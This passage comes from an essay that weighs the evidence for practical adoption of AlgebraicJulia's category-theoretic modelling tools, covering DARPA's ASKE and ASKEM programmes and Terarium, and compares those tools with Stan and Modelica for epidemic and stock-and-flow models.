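Patterson's core developers wrote or co-wrote all three main studies. They make up four of the epidemic paper's five authors, three of the stock-and-flow paper's five and three of the Decapodes paper's six. The best evidence of practical interest is the involvement of Nathaniel Osgood, a health modeller at the University of Saskatchewan who helped to design StockFlow. He is a domain expert who chose to work with the theorists, though as a co-author he isn't an independent adopter. The epidemic paper also reproduces equations that another team had derived by hand for a study of how people's movements spread disease. That is a good test of the software, but the other team didn't need it for their study.

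The largest trial was DARPA's programme ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling), which aimed to help experts maintain, reuse and adapt large collections of models (DARPA, 2022). The GATAS Lab at the University of Florida, which develops AlgebraicJulia, lists an ASKEM award of $5.8m from 2022 to 2025. Its partners were the Topos Institute and the University of Colorado Denver (University of Florida, *UF researchers enhance defense readiness through the language of mathematics*, 2022). One task in the January 2023 evaluation was to work out how a population's age structure affects an epidemic, which is the sort of question stratification addresses. *Evaluation Scenario 1* gives a worked answer. DARPA doesn't seem to have published scores or timings that would show how much the categorical tools helped.

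The most impressive figure comes from ASKE, ASKEM's predecessor. Joshua Elliott, who managed ASKE, reported a fiftyfold speed-up in extending an existing epidemic model with more dimensions and states, as quoted in Space War's *Leveraging AI to accelerate development of scientific models*. This apparently refers to the time people needed to extend the model, not the time the model took to run. The figure comes from the funder and doesn't separate the effect of the categorical tools from that of the programme's other methods. DARPA (2021) also described an outside use, in which the company Galois helped officials to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions and judge which best predicted the demand for intensive-care beds. This was Galois's component of ASKE, and DARPA didn't connect it with AlgebraicJulia.

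ASKEM's most visible product is Terarium, a workbench by the company Uncharted. Its documentation, DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, describes stratification by location or demographic group, probabilistic calibration, AI assistants that write code, and a solver that checks a model's outputs for unphysical predictions. It doesn't mention AlgebraicJulia or category theory. Neither does *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (Crouch, 2025), Uncharted's report that the journal *Science* had featured the tool. Some of the categorical work may well have influenced Terarium behind the scenes, but a user wouldn't need to know about it. The public code, in DARPA's *Terarium*, is now read-only.

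The nearest thing to independent adoption may be *AlgebraicAgents.jl* (Bíma et al., 2026), a package hosted by the drug company Merck for combining models from several formalisms into a hierarchy. It shares AlgebraicJulia's aim and part of its name, but this doesn't establish that Merck uses the theory. Other signs of use are modest. AlgebraicJulia's *Decapodes.jl* had 46 stars on a package listing copied in April 2025. *DiagrammaticEquations.jl*, the AlgebraicJulia package on which Decapodes depends, had 16 stars, two forks and 33 open issues, though it had also had 12 releases. Specialist scientific software often has few stars, so these figures are weak evidence of quality, but they suggest a small community.

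### Stan by the same criteria

Epidemiologists who never worked on Stan have used it for research that influenced public debate. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate infections in eleven countries from recorded deaths, and to infer how far lockdowns had reduced transmission. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used EpiNow2, a package built on Stan that estimates how many people each infected person infects. *A Bayesian approach to calibrate system dynamics models using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Andrade and Duggan, 2021) fitted stock-and-flow models in Stan to obtain posterior distributions for their rates.

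Widely used models can still be wrong. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) argued in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, a reply to the European study, that the data couldn't separate the effect of lockdowns from that of earlier measures. But a posterior gives critics something definite to test, whereas the Georgia model's best-fit rates have no measure of uncertainty.

Stan is clearly weaker than AlgebraicPetri at composition. A user who wants to add ten age groups has to rewrite the equations, and the compiler will accept a program in which mosquitoes turn into people. Other tools support composition without category theory. Engineers have connected components in Modelica since the late 1990s, under the rule that voltages at a connection are equal and currents balance. Bíma et al. also point to the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard that lets separate simulators run together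 as black boxes.

Defenders can reply that Stan dates from 2012 and Decapodes only from 2021, so it is fairer to ask what the newer tools make possible. One definition of stratification works for every typed disease model, and a physicist can combine equations in a new way without writing a solver. This reply is most convincing on speed, because nothing in the theory prevents Decapodes from using the kind of time-stepping that SU2 uses. It is less convincing on scale, because the published examples are small enough for one team to write by hand, while the benefits of composition should appear when many teams build parts of a large model. No one seems to have run a good test of this, in which several outside teams would build such a model, fit it to data and compare the effort with Stan or Modelica.
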